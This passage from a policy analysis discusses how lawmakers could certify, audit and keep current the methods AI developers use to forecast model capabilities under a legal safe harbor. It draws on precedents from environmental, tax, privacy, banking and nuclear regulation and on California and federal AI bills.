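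The 30-day limit for producing documents is reasonable after a run has finished but far too long during one. Since the file already exists, a few days should be enough.

Five years is probably too short a time to keep the file. A new elicitation method may reveal a miss long after release, and disputes can be slow. The Michigan court's 2025 ruling on Perrigo concerned the tax years 2009 to 2012. SB 1047 had a better rule, which would have required developers to keep test records for as long as the model was available plus five years. A forecasting law should adopt that rule and also require the developer to keep the file until any dispute over the forecast has ended. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, people can keep using the model indefinitely, so the developer would have to keep the file indefinitely too. Keeping the documents and logs that long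 is a small burden. Storing the smaller models securely for decades would be harder, so the law could let the developer delete them after a fixed period, perhaps ten years, if no dispute is open.

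## Choosing who certifies the procedure

A complete and properly dated file shows what a developer did, but somebody still has to decide whether it was good enough to earn protection. That work consists of three tasks:

- Approving a method for everyone. A certifier decides, for example, that any developer may forecast hacking scores by fitting a straight line to log-odds and taking the margin from backtests.
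- Approving one developer's version. The invented developer may plan to spend a third of its compute on reinforcement learning when its smaller runs spent a tenth. It then needs someone to accept, before training, the allowance it will add for the difference.
- Confirming that the developer followed the version it had approved. Someone checks the list of runs, reruns the code and sees whether it gives 64% and 74.7%.

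An auditor can truthfully report that a developer followed its procedure exactly, even if the procedure underestimates every model's capabilities. Readers can easily mistake such a report for evidence that the forecasts are accurate, so a certificate should state which of the three questions it covers.

The three tasks also differ in the access, speed and judgement they require. A certifier seldom has to approve a general method and can do most of that work in public, using published backtests. To approve a developer's version of the method, the certifier needs to see the confidential training recipe and must answer quickly, because the developer has already reserved the chips. Confirming compliance takes less original judgement but much fuller access to records.

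### The candidates

Five kinds of body could do some of this work.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Access to confidential data | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Must usually be built up | Strong, but exposed to lobbying and politics | The law can compel it | Slow at general rules, faster on single cases if well staffed |
| Government technical institute | Often the best in government | Strong, unless it needs developers' goodwill | Often voluntary | Fast at testing, but usually cannot issue binding decisions |
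| Standards body | Broad, much of it from industry | Weak where developers' staff write the text | Little | Often years |
| Licensed private verifier | Potentially high, since it can pay market salaries | Depends on who chooses and pays it | By contract or under the law | Weeks |
| Court after the event | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Very strong | It can order disclosure | Years, and only after a miss |

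A court cannot give a developer certainty before training, so it is better suited to hearing appeals. A standards body could write useful definitions, such as what counts as a smaller run, but if it took three years to agree on a standard, developers would already have abandoned the methods it described.

The choice between public and private bodies is harder because so few people have the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, gives an idea of how small the field is. By the time it was published, one contributor had moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives developers' safety reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. Any certifier, public or private, will hire from the same group of people as the companies it checks, and some of its staff will hope to work for those companies later.

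Expertise in testing models is also less settled than expertise in auditing financial accounts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge", partly because it is so hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend. That description concerns existing models, whereas a forecasting certifier needs to understand both the test and how scores on it change with compute.

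### How US air-quality rules divide the work

American air-pollution law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. To get a permit to build a large new plant in an area with acceptable air, a company must show that the plant will not cause or contribute to a breach of air-quality standards. The company cannot measure emissions from a plant that does not exist yet, so it must predict their effect with a computer model.

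The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) names its preferred models in Appendix W to Part 51 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. AERMOD is the preferred model for most predictions within 50 kilometers of a plant. The company enters the planned emissions, chimney heights, the shape of the land and usually five years of weather records, and AERMOD calculates pollutant concentrations at points around the site.

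A company that wants to use a different model needs approval, and Appendix W offers three grounds for it:

- The alternative gives practically the same answer, within 2% of the preferred model's.
- The alternative performs better than the preferred model when tested against measured pollution for that kind of application.
- No preferred model suits the case. The company then has to show, among other things, that the alternative has had scientific peer review, that the necessary data exist and that the model has no inappropriate bias. It must also agree a protocol for using the model.

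The EPA approves the modeling method nationally. An EPA regional office decides on requests for exceptions, but needs the agreement of the Model Clearinghouse, a central EPA group that keeps decisions consistent across the country. The state agencies that issue most permits then review how each company ran its model.

A forecasting law could copy most of this. In the invented example, the two rival equations gave central forecasts 9 and 13 points below the default line's 64%, so neither would pass a test of practical equivalence. A developer that preferred one of them would have to show with backtests that the equation predicts hacking scores better than the default. A lower forecast alone would not justify approval. The rule also lets developers adopt better methods, which a single compulsory equation would prevent.

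The Clearinghouse publishes its decisions, so applicants can see what earlier ones had to prove. A forecasting certifier could also publish its reasons, leaving out the details of how the model was trained. This would give competitors some protection against a rival that had quietly negotiated an easier procedure.

But capability forecasting is a younger science than air modeling. The physics of smoke plumes does not change, and the EPA could test AERMOD against field measurements from many sites. A certifier judging an alternative forecasting method might have only a handful of comparable training runs to test it against, some made with techniques developers no longer use. It should expect to refuse more requests than the EPA does, or to approve them with wider margins.

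A modeling approval also protects a factory owner less than a safe harbor would protect an AI developer. The permit normally sets emission limits, which the owner must meet no matter how good the original prediction was.

### Agreeing one developer's method in advance

Advance pricing agreements are a closer precedent for approving one developer's version of a procedure. A multinational whose records protect it from transfer-pricing penalties may still have to argue with the IRS about whether its method was reasonable. To avoid this, it can ask the IRS to agree to a method in advance, usually for at least five years.

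The company proposes the transactions the agreement will cover, the pricing method and a set of "critical assumptions", which are facts whose change might make the method inappropriate. A typical one is that the business will stay substantially the same. The company reports every year on whether it applied the method and whether the assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, the company and the IRS try to revise the agreement, and if they cannot, it ends.

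Scaling laws depend on similar assumptions, so the invented developer's agreement might state that:

- the planned run will use no more than 10^27 operations;
- reinforcement learning will take no more than a third of the compute;
- the share of code in the training data will stay within two percentage points of its share in the smaller runs;
- the developer will not adopt a training technique that it did not use in any of the smaller runs.

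If the developer decided halfway through the run to double the amount of reinforcement learning, it would have to tell the certifier before making the change. The approval would lapse unless the two agreed on a new allowance. The developer's engineers can apply a list of specific changes that must be reported without needing a lawyer. A general duty to report "material changes" would be harder to apply and easier to dispute.

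The parties also need to know which mistakes end the agreement. In 2011 the IRS cancelled two agreements with Eaton, a manufacturer of electrical equipment, because of calculation errors that the company had found and corrected itself. The Tax Court ruled in 2017 that the errors did not justify cancellation, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2022, holding that the IRS had to prove grounds for cancelling under the agreements' own terms. A forecasting approval should specify, for instance, that a corrected arithmetic error does not end the approval unless the correct figure would have brought the upper bound to the trigger.

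A safe harbor should not copy the slow pace of advance pricing agreements, which often take three years or more to conclude. That delay is tolerable only because a company can adjust its prices and tax returns afterwards, whereas a developer can't undo a training run. If approval of its forecasting procedure took even six months, a developer would probably train without it or choose an outdated method that needed no approval. A deadline of about 20 working days seems more realistic, provided the request covers only departures from a default method that the certifier knows well.

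Federal law also keeps the agreements confidential, which protects business secrets but prevents anyone outside the IRS from comparing the terms different companies obtained. The forecasting certifier should follow the Model Clearinghouse's approach to disclosure instead.

### Private programs and the TRUSTe case

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets private bodies check compliance with its rules on how websites and apps collect data from children under 13. Industry groups and companies can submit their own guidelines to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rules and approves guidelines that protect children at least as well. A website that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the rules.

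The FTC decides whether to approve each program within 180 days of its application. The program must review every member at least once a year and have ways of disciplining those that break the guidelines. The FTC therefore approves the method, while the private program decides whether each company has followed it.

TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites, ran one of the approved programs. It told the public that it recertified every company with a seal each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this recertification in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. The allegation concerned its privacy seals generally, and the children's program was only one part of these. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

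TRUSTe settled for $200,000. It also had to give the FTC more detail each year about its children's program and keep records of that work for ten years. The FTC left TRUSTe's approval in place.

The standard TRUSTe was meant to apply had no obvious flaws, but TRUSTe did not do all the reviews. Its customers had little reason to complain, since they kept their seals with less effort. For most of that period, the FTC was also poorly placed to notice, because approved programs did not have to send it yearly summaries of their reviews until 2014. Under a forecasting law, the regulator should receive every completed check, with the name of the person who reran the fit. A certifier that skipped a check would then have to fabricate one to hide the omission, which is much more serious than skipping it.

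The FTC has been slow to use its strongest sanction. It approved the first programs in 2001, but none left the list under pressure until 2021, when Aristotle International withdrew its program after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

### Competing certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the best-known case for private AI certifiers. Dean Ball, a policy writer, published it before he advised the White House on AI, and he is the adviser in Carnegie's list who moved to OpenAI. Under his plan, a government body would license several private organizations to set standards for AI developers and certify those that met them. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The early version of SB 813 followed much the same plan.

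Ball argues that a government agency will struggle to hire enough specialists and to rewrite its rules as fast as the technology changes. Private certifiers can pay more, specialize and drop a bad test without a year of rulemaking. Competition would give them a reason to find cheaper methods that achieve the same safety. The government would still decide who may certify.

Critics object that a developer choosing among certifiers will pick the most lenient one. If one certifier approved the log-odds line and another approved a line through the raw percentages, the invented developer could lower its central forecast from 64% to 51% by changing certifiers. That would largely defeat the rules against choosing an equation after seeing the scores. This could happen even if each certifier sincerely believed in its own method.

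Ball replies that the government audits the certifiers and can revoke the license of any that ignores violations. If developers lose their protection when their certifier loses its license, they also have a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

The threat of revocation deters leniency only if somebody notices it, and the results of a few forecasts will not reliably reveal it. Suppose, for simplicity, that a sound method misses 5% of the time and a lenient one 15%, and that a certifier's developers file ten independent forecasts. A regulator that revoked the license after two misses would catch a lenient certifier only about 46% of the time and would punish a sound one about 9% of the time. The regulator would learn more by redoing a sample of the forecasts itself. That requires technical staff, so private certification reduces the government's need for experts less than Ball's argument suggests.

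Taking protection away from every client of a failed certifier would also punish developers who made careful forecasts, and a regulator may hesitate to revoke a certifier's license if doing so exposes half the industry to fines. It would be fairer to let runs already under way keep their protection, unless the developer knew of the failure, and to require new runs to use another certifier. Developers would then have less reason to choose a certifier carefully, but the regulator could more easily revoke a license.

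Competition among auditors is much less dangerous when they only check whether a developer followed the approved version of its procedure. A lenient auditor can still overlook a missing run, but it can't change the procedure's equation. The regulator could reduce the remaining risk by assigning auditors to developers, so that an auditor wouldn't lose business by reporting a fault. Private firms could then supply skilled staff without competing on leniency.

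### California's designation scheme and registry

Under California's SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate private AI verifiers. By 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the agency must develop the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. This deadline applies to the rules, so the first verifier may be designated later.

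An applicant must submit its qualifications and its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result.

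This payment rule stops a developer from buying a favorable report outright, but the developer still chooses the verifier and can give next year's work to another one after an unwelcome report. A verifier can be suspended on broader grounds, including misrepresentations in audit reports, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

The state leaves most of the substance to the verifiers. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a dedicated standards and safety commission and covered assessments made under an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law instead has the agency convene working groups to help identify standards, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive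 that safety audits work best where there is a standard or a defined set of expectations, and called the new laws a small step toward one.

Nobody has to use a designated verifier. The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. An audit counts only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, so a developer's legal incentive to buy one is modest.

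Governor Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, no unregistered person may offer, sell or carry out an audit that the law covers. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

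Registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the enacted version doesn't mention a waiting period, so an auditor could apparently give a developer a favorable report and start negotiating a job there right afterward. In a field with so few specialists, a 12-month ban might have kept some good people out of auditing, but there is more reason to include one in a forecasting law that protects developers from fines.

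### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more demanding. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private "independent verification organizations". The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would cover the invented developer's run. Only "very large" developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. These are companies that over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

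The bill assigns two of the tasks described above to different reviewers. Any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The licensed verifier would assess whether a very large developer's framework and precautions were adequate, which an auditor's approval would not show.

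Verifiers would propose their own methods, as in California, but the Under Secretary could license one only after finding every part of its plan adequate. They would also have to explain how their methods would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier that:

- had submitted a materially misleading plan, or failed to follow its plan in a way that materially impaired its work;
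- had lost its independence from the AI industry;
- used methods that technology had made obsolete;
- had verified models whose risks turned out not to be acceptably controlled, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

The last ground for revoking a verifier's license is based on results. Applying it to forecasts would repeat the mistake of punishing every miss. A forecasting law should make repeated misses a reason to inspect the certifier's work, and allow revocation only if the work was poor.

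The bill is a good model for access and speed. Developers must give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Verifiers report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a draft that the government never sees. If new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the verifier has seven days to submit a new report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings.

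The bill would bar people harmed in an AI catastrophe from suing a licensed verifier that had assessed the model, except over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might risk entering the market without some such protection. But it would leave the threat of losing the license as the main incentive for verifiers to be careful, and the children's privacy programs suggest that a regulator may rarely carry out that threat.

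Congress has not passed the bill. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill's contents come from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. That proposal's requirements for safety frameworks closely track existing state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

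In September, OpenAI endorsed the idea of mandatory independent audits, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, though it backed only parts of the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce their own bipartisan bill before the November election. By late November, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released a revised outline with an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, but committees were still fighting over who should lead (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*).

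### Who could approve a forecasting method

None of these American schemes gives a body an express mandate to approve capability forecasting methods. SB 813 requires California's agency to consider how well an applicant can assess a system or model "in operation", a phrase that does not cover models that have yet to be trained. An applicant could include forecasting among its proposed methods, and the law does not forbid the agency from accepting it, but designating the applicant would not make that method an approved procedure. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and the official digest describes no role for the agency in choosing forecasting methods.

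The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would require a developer's safety framework to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk that its models will exceed its risk thresholds. This assessment could well involve a forecast. But the provision does not specify the assessment's method, timing or required accuracy, and the bill's sections on frameworks, audits and verifiers set no penalty for an inaccurate forecast. In Europe, the Commission can consider a provider's scaling analysis, but only for that provider's model, and it has no list of accepted methods.

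A legislature that wanted a forecasting safe harbor would therefore have to create the mandate to certify procedures. The simplest way would be to let one regulator approve and publish a default method. A government technical institute would run the backtests and advise the regulator on each decision. The same regulator would rule on developers' requests for exceptions, so that no developer could get an easier equation approved elsewhere. Private auditors, licensed and assigned by the regulator, would confirm that each developer had followed its approved version.

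This arrangement concentrates much power in one body, which may cling to a poor method or give in to political pressure. Developers should be able to appeal to a court, and anybody should be able to submit backtests showing that another method does better. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to answer requests within weeks. If the legislature won't fund them, a few licensed verifiers could approve exceptions instead, with a central group like the Model Clearinghouse holding a veto. Letting each verifier approve its own method would be cheaper still, but developers could then pick the verifier whose method gives the forecasts they want.

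## Keeping the approved procedure current

A regulator can approve a forecasting method only on evidence from existing models. If developers then change how they build models, a company can follow the method exactly, keep perfect records and still underestimate its models' capabilities.

Suppose that a year after the regulator approves the log-odds line, developers find a reinforcement learning method that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of very large models but does nothing for small ones. The invented developer's smaller runs score the same as before, so its 95% upper bound stays at 74.7%. But a typical model of the planned size now scores about 75%, so about half of such models will exceed a bound that only one in twenty should exceed. The safe harbor will excuse all the developers that relied on that bound.

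### Signs that the trend has moved

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. For non-reasoning models, the figure was 6 points a year.

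By late 2026, a forecast based on the older trend would have been much too low. Extended to 9 November 2026, the trend gives an index score of about 146. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported its score as 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The newer trend was much more accurate, though it was also too low. The last model Epoch AI used to fit it was Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June with a score of 162.5. Five months at 14 points a year adds about 6 points, for a score of about 168 in November. Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above that, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that date runs from about 164.4 to 173.9, so the model scored at its upper edge.

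That alone is weak evidence of another acceleration, because about one new frontier model in twenty should score above the upper edge even if the trend is right. Scores also change between editions of the index. Lee gave Astra 166 instead of 169 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so part of the gap may come from rescoring.

METR had better evidence, because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a certifier relying on public sources would have had to take much of this on trust.

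These are all trends over time, but the approved procedure extrapolates over compute. If developers were training bigger models with the same recipe, the index could rise faster without the forecasts becoming less accurate. A forecasting method becomes outdated when the same amount of compute starts to produce more capability than it used to.

This has probably happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines fit those three best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Over the same few months, developers began using more compute when a model answers a question and more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and a curve fitted to pre-training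 compute would miss both changes.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pre-training will become less effective as companies find other ways to improve their models. Part of his case was that gains from pre-training might be stalling because good training text was running out, though he acknowledged that this was disputed. Even if those gains continue, a growing share of improvement from other sources is reason enough to update a forecasting procedure.

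The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train for these conditions. WeirdML V2 also had little data from before the change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and math, where a computer can check the answer. A hacking benchmark is probably similar to those three, since a program can usually check whether an attack worked.

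However, a model's scores can diverge even on closely related skills. Lee found that Astra led the overall index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. A jump in a general index is therefore a reason to re-examine a forecasting method, but the regulator needs backtests on the benchmark named in the law to tell whether the method still works.

### The health-privacy list

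US health-privacy law has a safe harbor that has barely changed in 25 years. The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act lets hospitals and insurers share patient records freely once nobody can reasonably use them to identify a patient. One way to qualify is through the safe harbor, which requires them to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, fax numbers, full-face photographs and most dates more precise than a year. They must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left.

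The other way is to have a statistical expert determine that the risk of identification is very small and document the analysis. This costs more, and two experts may disagree, but an expert can account for a new technique as soon as it appears.

The list, which the Department of Health and Human Services settled in 2000, does not mention genome sequences. In 2013 Gymrek and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used public genealogy websites to work out surnames from anonymous genomes, and had then identified some of the people by adding their age and state. A hospital that follows the list can keep a patient's state, and their age if they are under 90. The list was meant to give hospitals certainty, but they can't be sure whether its last item, which covers any other unique identifying "characteristic", includes genomes.

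A forecasting law needs its exceptions route for the same reason, because some developers' techniques will advance faster than the default method. The actual-knowledge condition is also worth copying. A developer that measured the 0.5 gain from the new kind of reinforcement learning but still filed the old forecast should not be able to rely on the default.

One item on the list stays current without amendment because it relies on current census data. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a patient's ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Drafters could keep the forecasting margin current in the same way, by having developers use the standard error from the regulator's latest published backtests instead of a fixed 0.3.

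### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An approval with an expiry date ends unless the regulator renews it, whereas one with only a scheduled review stays in force even if the review never happens. Some experts who assess health data already put a time limit on their findings, though the privacy rule does not require it.

California's SB 813 takes the weaker approach. The enacted text, as posted on GovBuddy, requires the state agency to "regularly review" its criteria for AI verifiers and revise them as technology changes, but sets no interval. Verifiers must report on their methods each year, with the first report due no sooner than 12 months after designation. At the recent rate, the frontier would rise 14 points on Epoch AI's index in those 12 months. The Clean Air Act's schedule, which requires an air-quality modeling conference at least every three years, would allow even longer gaps.

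A 12-month expiry date with quarterly checks seems about right for capability forecasts. Zhang and colleagues rechecked their compute-to-score boundary at a similar pace, mostly using three-month periods. They expect that a new kind of training recipe would lead too many models to score above the boundary, and they recommend refitting the boundary when that happens. They also found that choosing carefully which models to test gave nearly the same boundary with about 20% of the testing budget, so frequent checks need not require a large budget.

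Reviewers also have to decide whether to change the equation, and Epoch AI's test of its eight curves is a useful example. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions over the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It then dropped observations to see whether the ranking changed. Several curves that bend upward did almost as well as the two straight lines, so the data were not enough to determine the exact rate of growth.

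The date of the change was uncertain too. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that progress sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, five months before the first reasoning models came out. A regulator that waited for agreement on what had changed and when would leave a faulty method in force for a long time. If the evidence shows that forecasts are too low but doesn't point to a better equation, the regulator should keep the old equation and widen the margin.

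The annual review should cover the benchmark as well as the method. A method can keep predicting a benchmark accurately after the benchmark has stopped tracking the ability that matters, and no backtest of the method would reveal this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

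Expiry dates leave developers without protection if the regulator is late. The law could allow one three-month extension with a wider margin. The wider margin would push the invented developer's bound over the trigger, but a developer with a central forecast of 40% could carry on as before.

### Withdrawal after poor results

Bank supervisors have long judged forecasting models by counting their failures. To decide how much capital to set aside against trading losses, some banks use their own models to calculate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under a framework the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 1996, supervisors count the "exceptions", which are the days in the last 250 on which a bank lost more than that. A sound model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

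Four or fewer exceptions have no consequence. A bank with five to nine generally has to hold more capital, with the amount rising for each additional exception, but it can argue that its model was not at fault. With ten or more, supervisors presume that the model is faulty, because a sound model has only about a 0.03% chance of producing that many in 250 days, compared with about an 11% chance of producing at least five.

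A forecasting regulator could use the same idea. An exception would be any finished model that scores above its forecast's upper bound, whether or not it reaches the trigger. Counting exceptions gives the regulator more evidence than counting forecast misses, because a model that scores 50% against a bound of 40% also provides evidence about the method. The test works better with 90% bounds than with 95% bounds, since a sound method then produces enough exceptions to count. Developers could file both. The invented developer's 90% bound would be 72.6%.

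Suppose the regulator looks at 20 independent forecasts. If the bounds are sound, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(20,k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k)

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k forecasts out of 20. Adding up the chances for each count from five upwards gives about 4%. If the true exception rate is 30%, the same calculation gives about 76%. The table shows how the choice of cut-off affects the result.

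| Exceptions needed to act | Sound method (10%) | True rate 20% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 79% | 96% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% | 89% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 20% | 58% |

Inspecting a method at four exceptions and withdrawing it at five seems a fair compromise, although a method whose bounds fail twice as often as they should would avoid withdrawal nearly two times out of three.

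The test would also be slow. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a new record on its index between September 2024 and June 2026, or about seven a year. Even if variants such as o3 and o3-pro counted as separate forecasts and every developer used the same method, collecting 20 forecasts would take nearly three years. By then, few developers would still use the techniques that the first forecasts covered. A law that covered more models would produce results faster, though many would come from weaker models.

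A more serious problem is that the forecasts are not independent. When one company finds a better way to do reinforcement learning, others soon copy it, and their forecasts fail together. In an extreme case, the 20 forecasts fall into four groups of five, and in each group either all the models exceed their bounds or none do. One bad group is then enough to reach five exceptions. With a sound method, the chance of at least one bad group is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, so the regulator would withdraw it about eight times as often as in the table. If the true rate is 30%, the chance is 1 − 0.7^4, which is still 76%.

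Banks had this problem in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted every market at once and good models produced a run of exceptions. The European Union let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in a bank's model. A forecasting regulator should be slower to grant such relief, because markets calmed down after the shock, but developers will keep using a new training technique, and the method would keep underestimating capabilities until somebody corrected it.

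Smaller models can provide much of the missing evidence. A government institute could collect 100 cases in which the method forecasts the capabilities of a model trained with 10^23 operations from runs of up to 10^21, the same hundredfold gap as in the invented example. If the cases were independent, a sound method would produce 16 or more exceptions about 4% of the time, while a method with a true exception rate of 20% would do so about 87% of the time. With 20 forecasts and the same risk of a false alarm, the test would detect the 20% rate only 37% of the time.

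The institute would need to use up-to-date training recipes and draw its cases from many developers, because 100 variants of one model would provide little more evidence than one. Even then, backtests at this scale would not reveal a technique that helps only very large models, like the one at the start of this section. The regulator should therefore also look at the size of each exception at the frontier. In the invented example, a score of 82% would be three standard errors above the central forecast. If errors are normally distributed and the standard error is right, a result at least that high should occur about once in 740 forecasts, so a single one would justify an investigation.

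### Reporting errors in the method

Counting exceptions reveals a fault in the procedure only after several models have exceeded their forecasts. An engineer who finds a bug in the standard fitting code, for example, may notice the fault much sooner.

US nuclear regulation requires companies to report errors they discover in an approved safety model. Before operating a reactor, a company must use an approved computer model to show that the emergency cooling system would cope if the reactor lost its coolant. Among other limits, the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must stay at or below 2,200°F. Under 10 CFR 50.46, the company must estimate the effect of every change it makes to the model or its application, and of every error it finds in either.

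The deadline depends on the size of the effect:

- The company reports small errors and changes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at least once a year.
- If they alter the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F, it must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis or taking other action.
- If the corrected result breaks one of the safety limits, it must also propose immediate steps to bring the plant back within them.

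The 50°F threshold applies to the running total of corrections, regardless of whether each one raises or lowers the temperature. Errors of +30°F and −30°F cancel out in the model's answer, but their sizes add up to 60°F, so the company has to report them. This is sensible because a model with two sizeable errors is less trustworthy than one with none, even if both give the same answer.

A forecasting law could require developers to report corrections once they total two percentage points of the upper bound, without letting increases and decreases cancel out. Suppose the hypothetical developer finds one mistake that had lowered its bound by 1.4 points and another that had raised it by 1.3. The corrected bound is 74.8%, still below the 75% trigger, but the corrections total 2.7 points, so the developer must report them. It should also have to report any correction, however small, that takes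 the bound to 75% or above. While a run is in progress, 30 days is too long to allow for these reports, and the three working days suggested earlier for checkpoint results would suit them too.

The nuclear rule puts the duty on the company that runs or plans to build the plant. For forecasts, certifiers and auditors should also have this duty, because an auditor that reruns the code for several developers is well placed to notice a shared bug. The regulator should then warn everyone else who uses the method. If the error comes from a secret training technique, the regulator can publish the size of the correction without describing the technique.

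Developers will report errors only if reporting them is safe. A developer that reports promptly should keep its protection for the work it has already done, even if the error was its own. It should lose the protection if it knew about an error that mattered and did not report it.

### Runs that began under an older version

Suppose that three weeks into the hypothetical developer's run, the regulator finishes a review and raises the standard error from 0.3 to 0.35. The upper bound would then be 76%, above the trigger. Applying the new version of the procedure would penalize the developer for relying on the rules in force when it committed its compute, but applying the old one would let a run now considered riskier continue without the duties.

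For ordinary revisions, the version in force on the day the developer filed its forecast should govern the whole run, so that the developer knows before training whether it is protected. The run should have to start within 30 days of the filing, so that a company can't file a dozen forecasts just before a stricter version takes effect. The old version should cover only the run described in the forecast, and a developer that later adds compute or another round of reinforcement learning would need a new forecast under the current version. A developer could switch to a newer version before training starts, but it would have to adopt all of it rather than combine the new equation with the old margin.

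If the regulator suspends a method because its forecasts are badly wrong, developers in the middle of a run should have ten working days to recalculate their bounds with an interim correction. A developer whose new bound reaches the trigger should take on the duties only for the rest of the run, as a developer with a high checkpoint score does.

### Urgent suspension

Only the regulator should be able to suspend a method, acting on advice from the technical institute that runs the backtests. A private certifier would have a conflict of interest, because a suspension would hurt some of its clients and sometimes help others by hurting their rivals. Auditors, developers and outside researchers should be able to request a suspension, and the regulator should have to respond within a few days.

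The law should list in advance the grounds for suspending an approved method. They could include a finished model that scores more than three standard errors above its central forecast, a reported error that moves typical bounds by five points or more, and backtests showing that a technique already in wide use makes the method fail. A suspension would last 30 days and could be extended once. It would then lapse unless the regulator withdrew or revised the method and published its reasons. Developers could appeal, but the suspension would stay in force during the appeal.

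The power to suspend the method on thin evidence is a strong one, and a regulator under political pressure could misuse it. But a mistaken suspension would do limited harm, because developers could still start new runs if they took on the duties first. The regulator could also suspend the method only for the models the evidence concerns, such as those that use more than a tenth of their compute for reinforcement learning.

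## Judging a claim after a missed forecast

Suspending a method affects only future forecasts. If a finished model has already reached the trigger, the regulator would normally decide first whether its developer pays the fine, and a court would hear any appeal. Both should take the questions in the same order and stop as soon as an answer settles the case.

| Question | Who has to prove the answer |
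|---|---|
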